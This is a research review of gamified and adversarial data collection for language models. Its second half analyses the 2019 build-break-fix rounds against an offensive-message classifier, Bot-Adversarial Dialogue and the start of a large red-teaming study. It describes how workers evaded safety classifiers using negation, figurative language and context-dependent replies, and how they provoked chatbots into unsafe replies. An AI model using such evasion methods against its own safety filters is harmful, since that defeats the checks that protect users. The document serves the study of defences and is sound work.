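| Competition with exactly 10 examples | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Competition with exactly 10 examples and no model feedback | 0.386 | 0.229 |
| Ordinary paid collection | 0.334 | 0.219 |

For the stronger model, the full method beat ordinary collection by 8.4 percentage points. The two versions in between help show how much of this gain came from each change to the method.

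Lifting the cap on examples added 1.6 points. Players wrote about 30% more examples without the cap, so the gain came mostly from extra data, which they wrote to compete for the prizes at no extra cost. Telling players whether the dragon already obeyed a command added another 1.6 points. The number of examples stayed fixed in this comparison, so the gain came from better-chosen examples.

The other 5.2 points are the difference between a competition without feedback and a flat fee. This is the largest difference and the hardest to interpret, because several things changed together. Players in the competition saw a table of scores, could win money, and had advice on how to win it. One worker who had tried both versions wrote that there was "zero reason to put any effort" into the version without a bonus. The researchers then barred people from doing both and repeated the experiments. Paying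 for performance still beat paying a flat fee with the new recruits, but this does not establish that the game mattered, since a bonus for good examples might have done as much without the leaderboard or the dragon game.

The smaller differences are also somewhat uncertain. Yang and colleagues trained each model ten times and found standard deviations of about 0.01, but this measures only the randomness of training. A different group of 30 workers might easily shift the result by a point or so.

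#### How the test set affects the result

Ordinary collection actually won on the simplest commands. The table gives the stronger model's accuracy by the number of actions in a command.

| | 1 action | 2 actions | 3 actions | 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.638 | 0.465 | 0.329 | 0.226 |
| Ordinary paid collection | 0.655 | 0.383 | 0.182 | 0.094 |

The overall result therefore depends on how many long commands the test set contains. The researchers pooled test examples from all four collections and a small pilot study. Three of the four collections were competitions, whose players had heard that longer commands were harder and had reason to write them. A model trained on competition data was thus tested largely on examples written by players like those who wrote its training data.

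Yang and colleagues also report results separately for each source of test examples. The competition's model led 0.418 to 0.343 on examples from the capped competition, but only 0.478 to 0.461 on examples from ordinary collection. The pilot is the most neutral of the three sources, because its workers described action sequences that a program had generated at random. On pilot examples, the competition's model led 0.377 to 0.348, although the competition had started from other examples in the same pilot, which may have helped.

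So the competition produced better training data even by its rival's test. The pooled test set explains much of the competition's lead, but not all of it. The lead falls from 6.8 points on the pooled set to 2.9 on the pilot and 1.7 on the ordinary examples.

### Players who work for nothing

Several of the same researchers later tried collecting data without paying anyone. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) released LIGHT, a free online role-playing game in which people chatted in character with a model in a fantasy world. Players earned stars for acting well, and the stars counted toward badges and a place on a leaderboard. The researchers trained the model on the players' side of the conversations over three rounds. As in Mechanical Turker Descent, the players were teaching the model and had no reason to attack it.

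More than 13,000 people played. Advertising was the main cost of collection, and each line of dialogue cost about a fifth as much as one from crowdworkers. The data also looked better. A model picked the right reply from 20 candidates 83.59% of the time after training on players' conversations, compared with 80.63% after training on the same number of examples from crowdworkers.

The test conversations came from the game, however, which favored the players' data. Over the three rounds, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.6% on conversations from the game, but only from 87.1% to 87.7% on the main set of crowdworkers' conversations. The two groups wrote differently. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers and "smiles" almost 13 times as often, and wrote much less about crops and harvests. People who play for fun write about what they enjoy, so their data suits a fantasy game but might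 not suit models built for other purposes.

### Games with an opponent

In other projects, players try to fool an opponent. In *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021), that opponent is another person. Each author writes a true or false claim based on a Wikipedia page, and a voter then sees two claims and has to find the false one. The voter starts with 120 points and loses some for every second that passes and every piece of evidence requested. If the voter answers correctly, the author gets the points the voter lost, so a voter who finishes with 80 points gives the author 40. If the voter answers wrongly, the author gets nothing. Authors therefore do best by writing claims that voters can judge correctly only after using a lot of time or evidence, and they have no reason to write impossible ones.

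Voters chose wrongly 20.4% of the time. The researchers also trained a classifier to guess whether claims were true without seeing any evidence. It was right on 61.9% of the game's claims, against 79.1% on FEVER, an earlier collection of claims by crowdworkers, so the wording of the game's claims gave fewer clues to whether they were true. But Google employees wrote the game's claims, and the software showed them which words would help a search program find the evidence. Either could account for some of the improvement.

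*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) is much closer to builder-breaker training. The researchers paid crowdworkers to write yes-or-no questions that a model would answer wrongly, and retrained the model five times along the way. Players earned 5 points for beating the model, 3 for a failed attempt, and extra points for using suggested words. Other players checked the questions. Questions cost an average of 17 cents each, against 33 cents for the earlier version of the dataset, although the researchers kept only 14,343 of the 144,682 questions.

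As the model in the game improved, players wrote harder questions. Larger models that took no part in the game answered 74% of the early questions correctly and 66% of the later ones. After the researchers added a chart of each player's results, the share of questions that beat the model rose from 26.8% in the previous ten days to 35% in the next ten. There was no comparison group without the chart, so the rise may have had another cause.

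The researchers then began telling players which of their questions had failed the check and deducting 3 points for each discarded question. Checkers' agreement with the players' answers rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the questions became easier for models. Talmor and colleagues think players avoided questions that might be too hard for the checkers. This is a problem for any game with breakers, because the breaks most likely to look invalid to a judge may include some of the most useful ones.

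### Do games improve the data?

None of these later projects ran the same task with and without the game, so their results can't separate the effect of playing from differences in workers, instructions and software. Studies that made this comparison had mixed results. *From Players to Participants* (2026) cites one in which agreement between raters rose from poor to moderate after researchers turned the task into a game. But *Game On?* (Gamboa, Niayeshnia and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which workers produced more labels with the game but more accurate ones without it, and another in which players concentrated on the game and did the task worse.

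Gamboa and colleagues then ran their own comparison, using the same task in both versions. Workers decided whether a box drawn on a photograph contained a car, and some also received points, badges and a progress bar. Among 470 workers, the additions made no significant difference to enjoyment, the number of sessions completed or accuracy. They had found the same in an earlier run with 89 workers. The task was very easy, though, and the points didn't depend on beating anyone, so the result is weak evidence about contests like the dragon game.

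A leaderboard may increase the amount of work people do more than its quality. Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, asked students to label how clearly Mount Fuji was visible in webcam pictures. In the two most comparable sessions, the typical student worked for 118 minutes with a leaderboard available and 95 minutes without one. Speed and agreement with a reference set hardly differed. The researchers did not assign students at random, and the session with the leaderboard also stayed open longer. But the result fits earlier controlled studies they cite, and dragon trainers similarly wrote 30% more examples once the cap was removed.

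Money seems to matter more than points. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes an experiment in which a leaderboard significantly improved workers' answers only when they knew that the top ten would receive a bonus. It also notes that leaderboards discourage people who join late, because the leaders are already far ahead. Mechanical Turker Descent reduces this problem by scoring each round separately. *A Model for Rapid Innovation* reports a randomized trial in All of Us, a large American health study. New participants who could earn money as well as points completed 17% more tasks than those who earned points alone. The points-only group completed 8% fewer tasks than people who had joined before points were introduced, though this comparison was not randomized.

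Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that payment can crowd out the interest people already have in a task. They cite an experiment in which preschool children who had been promised a reward for drawing later chose to draw less. They see games as a promising alternative, but knew of no game in machine learning that had kept collecting data over the long term. Their argument applies best to volunteers like the LIGHT players. Crowdworkers come for the money, and the dragon experiment suggests that they write better examples when part of their pay depends on the results.

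## The 2019 classifier for offensive messages, round by round

Two years after the dragon experiment, Dinan and colleagues ran a similar series of rounds in which crowdworkers attacked a model instead of teaching one. The researchers repaired the model and then had it attacked again, while the contests that inspired their study did not do both. The model was a safety classifier that reads one message and labels it offensive or safe. Chatbot developers want such filters because some users try to provoke bots. The developers of Tay, an early chatbot, shut it down after users attacked it in this way.

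### The baseline and the meaning of "offensive"

The researchers called their starting model $A_0$. They added a two-class output layer to BERT and trained the whole network on Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a public collection of comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. They used 114,656 comments for training and about 16,000 each for validation and testing. The collection labels six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and the researchers counted a comment with any of these labels as offensive.

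About 10% of these comments are offensive, far more than on Wikipedia itself. When Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built the original collection for *Ex Machina*, they found personal attacks in only 0.9% of a random sample of comments, too few to train a classifier well. They therefore added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others, and 16.9% of those were attacks. The six labels cover more than personal attacks, so the rate of offensive comments on Wikipedia may be somewhat above 0.9%, but it is probably much closer to 1% than to 10%.

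Dinan and colleagues counted a new message as offensive if the worker thought it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They chose this wording to cover many kinds of unacceptable content without imposing their own list. This standard is stricter than Wikipedia's, since a sneer at someone's job could fail it without being a threat or an obscenity. Some of $A_0$'s mistakes may therefore have come from learning a different definition.

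$A_0$ also did poorly when nobody was trying to fool it. A separate group of workers wrote offensive messages with no model to beat, and $A_0$ caught only 58% of those in the test set, compared with 82% of the offensive Wikipedia comments.

### The breakers' task

A worker typed a message that they considered offensive, and the system immediately showed whether the classifier had marked it "OK" or "NOT OK". If the classifier marked it "OK", the worker earned a point. Each worker could earn up to five points in a session and had two tries at each point, so that they could learn from the first failure. Half the time, the system suggested one of 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese, bowling or Arnold Schwarzenegger, to make the messages more varied.

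Workers received bonuses for "good effort", but their points did not affect their pay. They therefore had less reason than the dragon trainers to compete hard or to cheat.

In round 1, a message only had to get past $A_0$. From round 2 on, it had to get past both $A_0$ and the latest repaired model. Without this rule, a worker could have scored with a crude insult that the new model no longer detected. Fewer than 1% of the messages in rounds 2 and 3 got past the new model but not $A_0$.

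The breaker who wrote a message also decided whether it was offensive. Dinan and colleagues had other workers check each safe message but do not report doing the same for the offensive ones, which they describe as clearly offensive. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) describes a method that traces a classifier's mistakes back to the training examples that most influenced them. In this data, those examples included some with doubtful labels, such as "that sounds like bad coffee", labeled offensive, and a fond memory of sleeping with a cousin, labeled safe. These illustrations do not show how common doubtful labels are.

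In the same work, researchers tested the effect of bad labels by reversing 30% of the labels on 1,000 training examples from the adversarial data. Average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.19 for a model with 220 million parameters, but only from 0.96 to 0.83 for one with 62 billion. Errors by the judge may therefore matter less for large models, although 30% is probably far above the real error rate here.

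### The messages and the control group

Each round ended with 1,000 successful messages, so three rounds produced 3,000. Because all of them were offensive, the researchers added nine safe messages for each one, to match the mix in the Wikipedia data. The safe messages came from ConvAI2, a collection of conversations in which pairs of people get to know each other. Two workers had checked each safe message. The combined set had 30,000 messages, with 24,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. The test set for a single round has 900 safe messages and only 100 offensive ones.

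The control group wrote another 3,000 offensive messages by standard data collection, with otherwise the same instructions. The researchers divided these messages into three batches of 1,000 and mixed them with safe chat in the same proportion.

The figures here are from the original study. They agree with *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gives about 6,000 offensive messages in the adversarial data, including a further set that workers wrote as replies in conversations. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) instead puts the standard data at 8,000 offensive examples and the adversarial data at 16,000.

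After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the Wikipedia comments and all the adversarial data collected so far, producing $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ in turn. They trained the control models $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ on the Wikipedia comments and one, two and three batches of standard data, respectively. Finally, to get the best offensive-class F1 on validation data, they adjusted how readily each model labeled a message offensive. The validation data was adversarial for the $A$ models and standard for the $S$ models.

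### How the messages changed

The researchers counted how many offensive messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, and how many contained the word "not".

| Offensive messages | With profanity | With "not" | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all batches | 18.2% | 2.8% | 48.6 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 53.7 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 1.5% | 5.5% | 44.5 |
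| Adversarial, round 3 | 1.2% | 9.8% | 45.7 |

Profanity had nearly disappeared from the data by the end of round 1. Workers may still have sworn, but $A_0$ was good at spotting rude words, and messages it caught were left out of the data. The use of "not" rose most in round 3, after the models had trained on two rounds of attacks.

To look beyond single words, the researchers had people read 100 standard messages and 100 from round 1 without knowing which were which.

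| | Standard | Adversarial, round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offending words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

One message used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive. Others depended on facts about the world, such as that many cultures find eating cats offensive. A classifier that mostly looks for bad words would have trouble with both kinds.

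Random variation between two samples of 100 could explain any one of the differences in figurative language, world knowledge and sarcasm, although all three are in the expected direction. The fall in profanity is much too large to be chance, and the rise in negation probably is too. Nobody did the same reading for rounds 2 and 3, so the evidence that attacks kept getting subtler comes from the word counts and the models' performance.

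The adversarial sample also differed in its targets. Bullying made up 28% of it, compared with 60% of the standard sample, while messages about a protected class of people made up 25%, compared with 16%.

### How often the breakers won

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. The researchers reported how the models classified every message that workers tried.

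| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.60 |
| Messages that fooled every model in use | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% |
| Messages that fooled $A_0$ | 74.3% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Share of those that the newest model caught | – | 59% | 78% |

The second row is the fooling rate, if we accept the workers' judgment of what was offensive. Scores are higher than this rate might suggest because workers had two tries at each point. With a 31.1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in two tries is $1 - 0.689^2$, or about 53%, which would give 2.6 points out of 5.

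The third row shows that the breakers fooled the unchanged $A_0$ at least as often in round 3 as in round 1, so they probably hadn't run out of ideas. $A_1$ and $A_2$ caught most of the messages that would have beaten $A_0$, without having seen them before. This is good evidence that the repairs helped against new attacks.

The workers' scores don't measure false alarms, so a classifier that labeled every message offensive would have kept every worker at zero. The reported precision and recall imply that $A_0$ wrongly flagged 37 of the 2,700 safe chat messages in the test sets, compared with 61 for $A_1$ and 59 for $A_2$. The false-alarm rate therefore rose from 1.4% to a little over 2%, which is far too small an increase to explain the fall in the fooling rate.

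The scores also can't show whether the attacks caused the improvement. $A_0$ had been trained only on data from Wikipedia, and training on 1,000 ordinary offensive messages might have improved it too. The game included no control model, so this question has to be answered using the test sets.

### Scores on the test sets

The table gives each model's offensive-class F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

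| Test set | $A_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $S_3$ | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 51.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 10.8 | 26.4 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
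| Adversarial, all rounds | 0 | 27.4 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

#### Why some scores are zero

The zeros result from how the researchers collected the data. An offensive message entered the round 2 data only if both $A_0$ and $A_1$ had labeled it safe. $A_1$ therefore missed every offensive message in testing on that round, so its recall and F1 were zero. For the same reason, $A_2$ scores zero on round 3 and $A_0$ scores zero on all three rounds.

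A model that scores zero may still have stopped attacks, because the test set contains only messages that got through. $A_1$, for example, caught 68% of the messages that workers tried in round 2.

The zeros also pull down the scores in the bottom row. The gap there between $A_2$ (55.5) and $A_3$ (67.6) overstates the improvement, because $A_2$ could only score zero on round 3. On rounds 1 and 2, $A_3$ did slightly worse than $A_2$. The table gives one score per model, with no measure of how much it would vary across repeated training runs, so a difference of a point or two means little.

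#### What each repair achieved

Each repaired model caught at least half of the offensive test messages that had fooled the model before it, but the share fell every round. $A_0$ missed all 100 offensive messages in the round 1 test set, and $A_1$ caught 70 of them. $A_1$ missed all 100 in round 2, and $A_2$ caught 57. $A_2$ missed all 100 in round 3, and $A_3$, the final model, caught 50. None of these test messages were in the training data, so the models had learned something general about each round's attacks.

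#### The comparison with the control

On all three adversarial rounds together, $A_3$ scores 67.6 and $S_3$ scores 41.8, though both trained on the same number of new messages. $A_3$ caught 195 of the 300 offensive messages and wrongly flagged 82 of the 2,700 safe ones, while $S_3$ caught 86 and wrongly flagged 26.

More standard data would probably not have closed the gap. The third batch raised the control's score on standard messages by about two points, but its score on adversarial messages only rose from 41.7 to 41.8. Dinan and colleagues conclude that a classifier must be trained on adversarial data to withstand adversarial behavior.

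The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, partly because the researchers' final adjustment optimized $A_3$ for adversarial messages and $S_3$ for standard ones. Setting $S_3$ to flag messages more readily would have caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms. This probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because in round 3 $S_3$ caught only 8 offensive messages while wrongly flagging 9 safe ones, so it barely distinguished between the two.

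A more serious problem is that $A_3$ had trained on 800 other offensive messages from each round in the test. Those messages were written for the same task, to beat the same models, and may have come from the same people. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) collected hate speech over four rounds in a similar way. Their model did well when the same annotators had written both the training and the test messages, but its performance dropped substantially when they held out some annotators' messages for testing. Dinan and colleagues do not report separating their workers like this, so $A_3$ may have partly learned the habits of particular people.

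#### Attacks from a round the model had never seen

A fairer test of a model uses a round of messages that it did not train on and that were not chosen because they fooled it. The only adversarial model in the table tested this way is $A_1$, on round 3. It scores 32.1 and catches 22 of the 100 offensive messages. $S_3$ scores 13.7 and catches 8, even though it trained on three times as many new messages.

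Training on the round 1 attacks therefore helped $A_1$ detect attacks from two rounds later. The test was also rather hard on $A_1$, because every message in it had gotten past $A_2$. $A_2$ had been trained on all of $A_1$'s data and more, so the test was less likely to include messages that $A_1$ could easily catch. $A_1$ did much better than the control on these new attacks but still missed 78 of 100.

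$A_3$ has no such score because the researchers ended the single-message attacks after round 3. In the next round, workers wrote replies within conversations, which is a different task. The 67.6 therefore measures how well $A_3$ handles more messages like those it trained on. We don't know how often workers would have beaten it in a fourth round of the original game.

#### Newer models on the same test

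The adversarial messages may be much easier for models other than the ones they fooled. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) adapted PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters, to the same task. They used prompt-tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short sequence of numbers placed in front of each message. With 80 examples, half of them offensive, PaLM beat the BERT model trained on all 24,000. T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, needed 500 examples to do the same.

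PaLM had already learned a great deal about language from its original training, and much of what BERT lacked in 2019 was that kind of knowledge. But the workers had looked for weaknesses in $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and never attacked PaLM. A high score on their messages shows that PaLM doesn't share most of those weaknesses, but not how well it would do against people looking for its own.

### The cost in false alarms

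The adversarial models caught more offensive Wikipedia comments than the baseline but also flagged more harmless ones.

| On Wikipedia comments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_0$ | 85.3% | 81.5% | 83.4 |
| $A_1$ | 78.6% | 84.3% | 81.3 |
| $A_2$ | 73.3% | 85.4% | 78.9 |
| $A_3$ | 71.4% | 86.1% | 78.0 |
| $S_3$ | 82.2% | 82.0% | 82.1 |

Precision fell in every round, by 14 points in total, while recall rose by less than 5 points. The share of flagged comments that were harmless rose from about one in seven with $A_0$ to two in seven with $A_3$. Precision fell by only 3 points for the control model $S_3$, so the adversarial data, or the accompanying adjustment, accounts for most of the loss.

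The pattern is similar on the standard messages. $A_3$ caught 92% of the offensive ones and $S_3$ caught 85%, but $A_3$'s precision was 77%, compared with 91% for $S_3$. Dinan and colleagues suggest that $A_3$ was fitted too closely to the adversarial task.

The way the data was collected may explain this. The breakers searched only for offensive messages that the model passed, not for harmless messages that it flagged. Each round therefore added hard offensive examples with no rude words in them, but the safe examples were still ordinary small talk. Training on such data is likely to make a model flag more messages, because few examples show which borderline messages are harmless. Beat the Machine had paid for both kinds of error in separate tasks, and Vidgen and colleagues also included difficult harmless messages in their data.

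The change in definition could have the same effect. Suppose $A_3$ learned the workers' stricter standard and flagged a Wikipedia comment that was unfriendly but not toxic. This would be a false alarm under the Wikipedia labels, although the workers might also have considered the comment offensive.

Finally, some of the loss may come only from the researchers' choice of threshold for flagging a message. A lower threshold raises recall and reduces precision even if the model is no worse at ranking messages by offensiveness. F1 scores at a single threshold can't distinguish this effect from a decline in the model's ability to rank messages.

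#### What happens when offensive messages are rare

These precision figures apply to a test set in which about 10% of comments are offensive. On a site where only 1% are, both models would have much lower precision. Let $\pi$ be the share of comments that are offensive, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the share of safe comments that the model wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

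With $\pi = 0.10$ and the reported precision and recall, $f$ is 1.56% for $A_0$ and 3.84% for $A_3$. If each model still catches the same share of offensive comments and flags the same share of safe ones, setting $\pi$ to 0.01 gives the last two columns of this table, which shows the expected results for 100,000 comments.

| | $A_0$, 10% offensive | $A_3$, 10% offensive | $A_0$, 1% offensive | $A_3$, 1% offensive |
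|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive comments caught | 8,153 | 8,607 | 815 | 861 |
| Safe comments flagged | 1,406 | 3,456 | 1,547 | 3,802 |
| Precision | 85.3% | 71.4% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| F1 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 |

If only 1% of comments were offensive, about two-thirds of $A_0$'s flags would be wrong, as would more than four-fifths of $A_3$'s. The difference in F1 between the two models would be 18 points, up from 5 when 10% of comments are offensive. Switching from $A_0$ to $A_3$ would add about 50 false alarms for each extra offensive comment caught, compared with between four and five at 10%.

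The exact figures depend a little on the share of offensive messages in the test set. The study lists the Wikipedia test set as 90.1% safe and 9.1% offensive, which adds up to 99.2%, so one of the numbers must be a misprint. If 9.1% is correct, precision at 1% would be 37% for $A_0$ and 20% for $A_3$.

The assumption of fixed error rates matters more. Many of the safe comments in the Wikipedia collection came from users shortly before or after they were blocked, so these comments may be angrier than typical ones. In ordinary traffic, both models might flag fewer of the safe comments, which would make their precision higher than in the table.

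A developer could also change the threshold. Dinan and colleagues chose theirs for data that was 10% offensive, and it would be far too low for a site where the rate is 1%. Wulczyn and colleagues set the threshold of their simpler classifier on randomly sampled comments, where attacks were rare. It flagged only 0.34% of the harmless comments and reached a precision of 63%, but its recall was also just 63%. With a higher threshold, $A_3$ would avoid many of its false alarms but miss some of the subtle attacks it had learned to catch over the three rounds.

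## Attacks that depend on the conversation or target the chatbot

The sentence "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own, but it is a cruel answer to someone who has just asked whether to hurt themselves. A classifier that reads one message at a time can't tell these cases apart. Dinan and colleagues used this example in their 2019 study to introduce the last experiment, in which workers wrote offensive replies within a conversation.

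### Harmless sentences as offensive replies

Each worker saw part of a friendly conversation from ConvAI2 and continued it with a reply that they considered offensive. The reply had to get past both the original classifier, $A_0$, and $A_3$, the final classifier from the single-message rounds. Both classifiers read only the reply. As before, workers had two tries to earn each of five points.

The average score rose from 1.6 in round 3 to 2.89, even though $A_3$ had trained on more attacks than any classifier the workers had faced before. Workers could now write replies that were offensive only in the context of the conversation. When one speaker mentioned a love of reading, a worker answered that "reading the menu doesnt count". The replies averaged 37 characters, compared with 46 for the messages in round 3, and only 1.6% contained profanity.

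The study also reports that 76.8% of the replies workers tried got past both classifiers, compared with 18.3% of messages in round 3. This doesn't fit the average score, because with two tries at each point, a 76.8% chance of success per try should give about 4.7 points out of 5. The same calculation comes within about 0.1 of the reported score in each of the three earlier rounds. Dinan and colleagues don't explain the difference. By either figure, the task had become easier for the breakers, but how much easier is unclear.

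#### Using the conversation

The researchers collected 3,000 offensive replies, added nine safe replies for each, and trained new classifiers with and without the preceding conversation. The table shows the F1 score for the offensive class, averaged over five training runs.

| Classifier | Reply only | Reply and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT, all text run together | 56.8 | 60.5 |
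| BERT, separate segments | 59.0 | 66.4 |

Including the conversation lowered the performance of fastText, the classifier that BERT had beaten on the Wikipedia comments. Because fastText averages words, a dozen harmless words about hobbies dilute the few that matter, and the average doesn't preserve who said what. BERT can relate a word in the reply to a word in an earlier message. It did better still when the researchers marked the conversation and the reply as separate segments. They added one learned vector to every word of the conversation and a different one to every word of the reply, which gave the network a signal for which message to judge. BERT's original training had marked pairs of sentences in the same way.

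BERT scored 59.0 without seeing the conversation, although every offensive reply had gotten past $A_3$. Many of the replies must therefore contain clues that don't depend on the conversation. Some of these clues may be stylistic, since the offensive replies came from people trying to beat a classifier and the safe ones from people making small talk.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, built a test that removes most such shortcuts. They collected about 11,000 message-reply pairs, mostly from Reddit, and kept only replies that seemed safe when read alone. Their classifier's F1, averaged over safe replies and five kinds of unsafe reply, was 84.0 with the preceding message and 70.6 without it.

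On the simpler task of separating safe from unsafe, the 2019 multi-turn classifier scored 59.3, averaged over the two classes, compared with 50.8 for random guessing. Sun and colleagues suspect that classifiers learn to ignore the conversation when many of their training examples are offensive on their own. But the definitions of unsafe also differed. The new test includes unqualified medical advice, which the 2019 classifier had not been trained to detect.

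Training on conversations also seems to have weakened the 2019 classifier against the older, single-message attacks. Xu and colleagues report that the multi-turn version scored 51.4 on them, compared with 67.6 for $A_3$. The loss may depend on the model. When they trained a larger classifier of their own on a new set of multi-turn attacks, its score on the single-message attacks fell only from 85.9 to 83.9.

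### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

In all these attacks, a person wrote the offensive message and a classifier tried to detect it. But chatbots can also produce offensive messages, and users may try to make them do so. In Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, Xu and colleagues asked workers to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most of the bots were versions of BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter Facebook chatbot trained largely on Reddit data.

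Each conversation lasted 14 turns, and the worker spoke first. After every reply from the bot, the worker estimated how many people would consider it unsafe, choosing from four levels: almost nobody, under 10% of the population, under half, or over half. Three other people later checked the labels. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots produced about a third of those.

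Insulting the bot worked fairly well, as bots answered about a third of offensive messages with something offensive, compared with 12.9% of safe messages. But existing classifiers could already detect obvious abuse, so the researchers changed the instructions to suggest that workers ask open questions about sensitive topics. They estimated with a statistical model that this doubled the odds of a worker marking the bot's reply as unsafe. According to the people who checked the labels, the odds rose by only about 20%. A worker who has just tried to provoke a bot may be more willing than an outsider to count a borderline reply as a success.

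The odds of an unsafe reply also rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, which Xu and colleagues attribute to workers discovering the particular bot's weaknesses. Workers who went on to complete many conversations were already better at the task in their first one.

#### A filter outside the chatbot

The researchers compared two main repairs. One places a safety classifier around the chatbot to check both the user's message and the bot's proposed reply. If the classifier flags either, the system instead sends a canned apology for not knowing what to say or changes the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, such as Cheetos.

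To improve the filter, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on the new conversations together with the older data. It reached an offensive-class F1 of 80.8 on test messages from the same collection, compared with 61.5 for the best classifier trained without the new data. A version trained on the new data but given only the latest message still scored 78.3, so most of the gain came from the new examples and little from the earlier messages in each conversation. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the examples being adversarial. However, they had no control group of ordinary conversations with bots, so some of the gain may come from training on the way bots write.

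#### Safety "baked in" to the chatbot

An outside filter needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads the chatbot can remove it. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to build the same behavior into the chatbot through its training data.

They ran a safety classifier over the training conversations. Wherever it flagged the latest message or the reply the chatbot was supposed to learn, they replaced that reply with a prepared one. In one example, somebody insults a man's looks, and the original answer, "So are you!", is replaced with an invitation to talk about paddleboarding. The finished chatbot has learned when to change the subject, so it doesn't need a classifier.

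Deleting the flagged examples would be simpler, but it would leave the chatbot with no examples of how to respond to abuse. Xu and colleagues note that their models often copy what the user writes, so a bot trained only on polite conversation might repeat an insult.

The builder must also choose how much weight to give the altered examples. At the lowest weight tested, a separate classifier flagged 7.5% of the bot's replies to Reddit conversations, and the bot changed the subject only 0.2% of the time. At the highest weight, the classifier flagged only 0.9%, but the bot changed the subject 66.1% of the time. It changed the subject only 0.2% of the time in friendly ConvAI2 conversations, so it had learned to distinguish the two settings.

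#### Safety and engagingness

Three people judged the safety of each system's replies in 180 adversarial conversations. To measure engagingness, people compared a conversation with the repaired bot to one with the original BlenderBot and chose which bot they would rather talk to at length.

| System | Safe replies | Preferred to original | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
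| Filter: 2019 multi-turn classifier | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| Filter: newer classifier, no attacks on bots | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Filter: classifier trained on attacks on bots | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Baked in, using the newer classifier | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |

None of the preferences in the table differs significantly from an even split. Baked-in training made the chatbot much safer than the original, with 75.6% safe replies, but using the same classifier as a filter worked better, with 87.2%. Training the filter on attacks against bots improved safety and reduced needless changes of subject, whereas repairs in the single-message rounds of 2019 had increased false alarms.

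The engagingness test shows that the repairs barely make the bot less engaging in ordinary conversation. It shows little about how users react to the repairs themselves, because the best filter was triggered only 0.3% of the time. Someone who wants to discuss a serious illness might find a bot less engaging if it suggests talking about Cheetos instead. The wording of the prepared response also matters. Only 40% of judges preferred a baked-in bot that gave the canned apology to the original bot, a significant difference.

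The 180 conversations used to test the best system came from attacks on six earlier ones, so they contain no attempts to find weaknesses in the new filter. The system still sometimes failed. When a user asked the bot whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, it called this a tough question and said it didn't know if it could. Adding the filter for sensitive topics raised the safety score by only about four conversations out of 180.

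### Red-teaming larger models

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger project at the AI company Anthropic, in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on language models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn, the system showed two possible replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to find a failure, and the choice produced a training example that ranked one reply below the other. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

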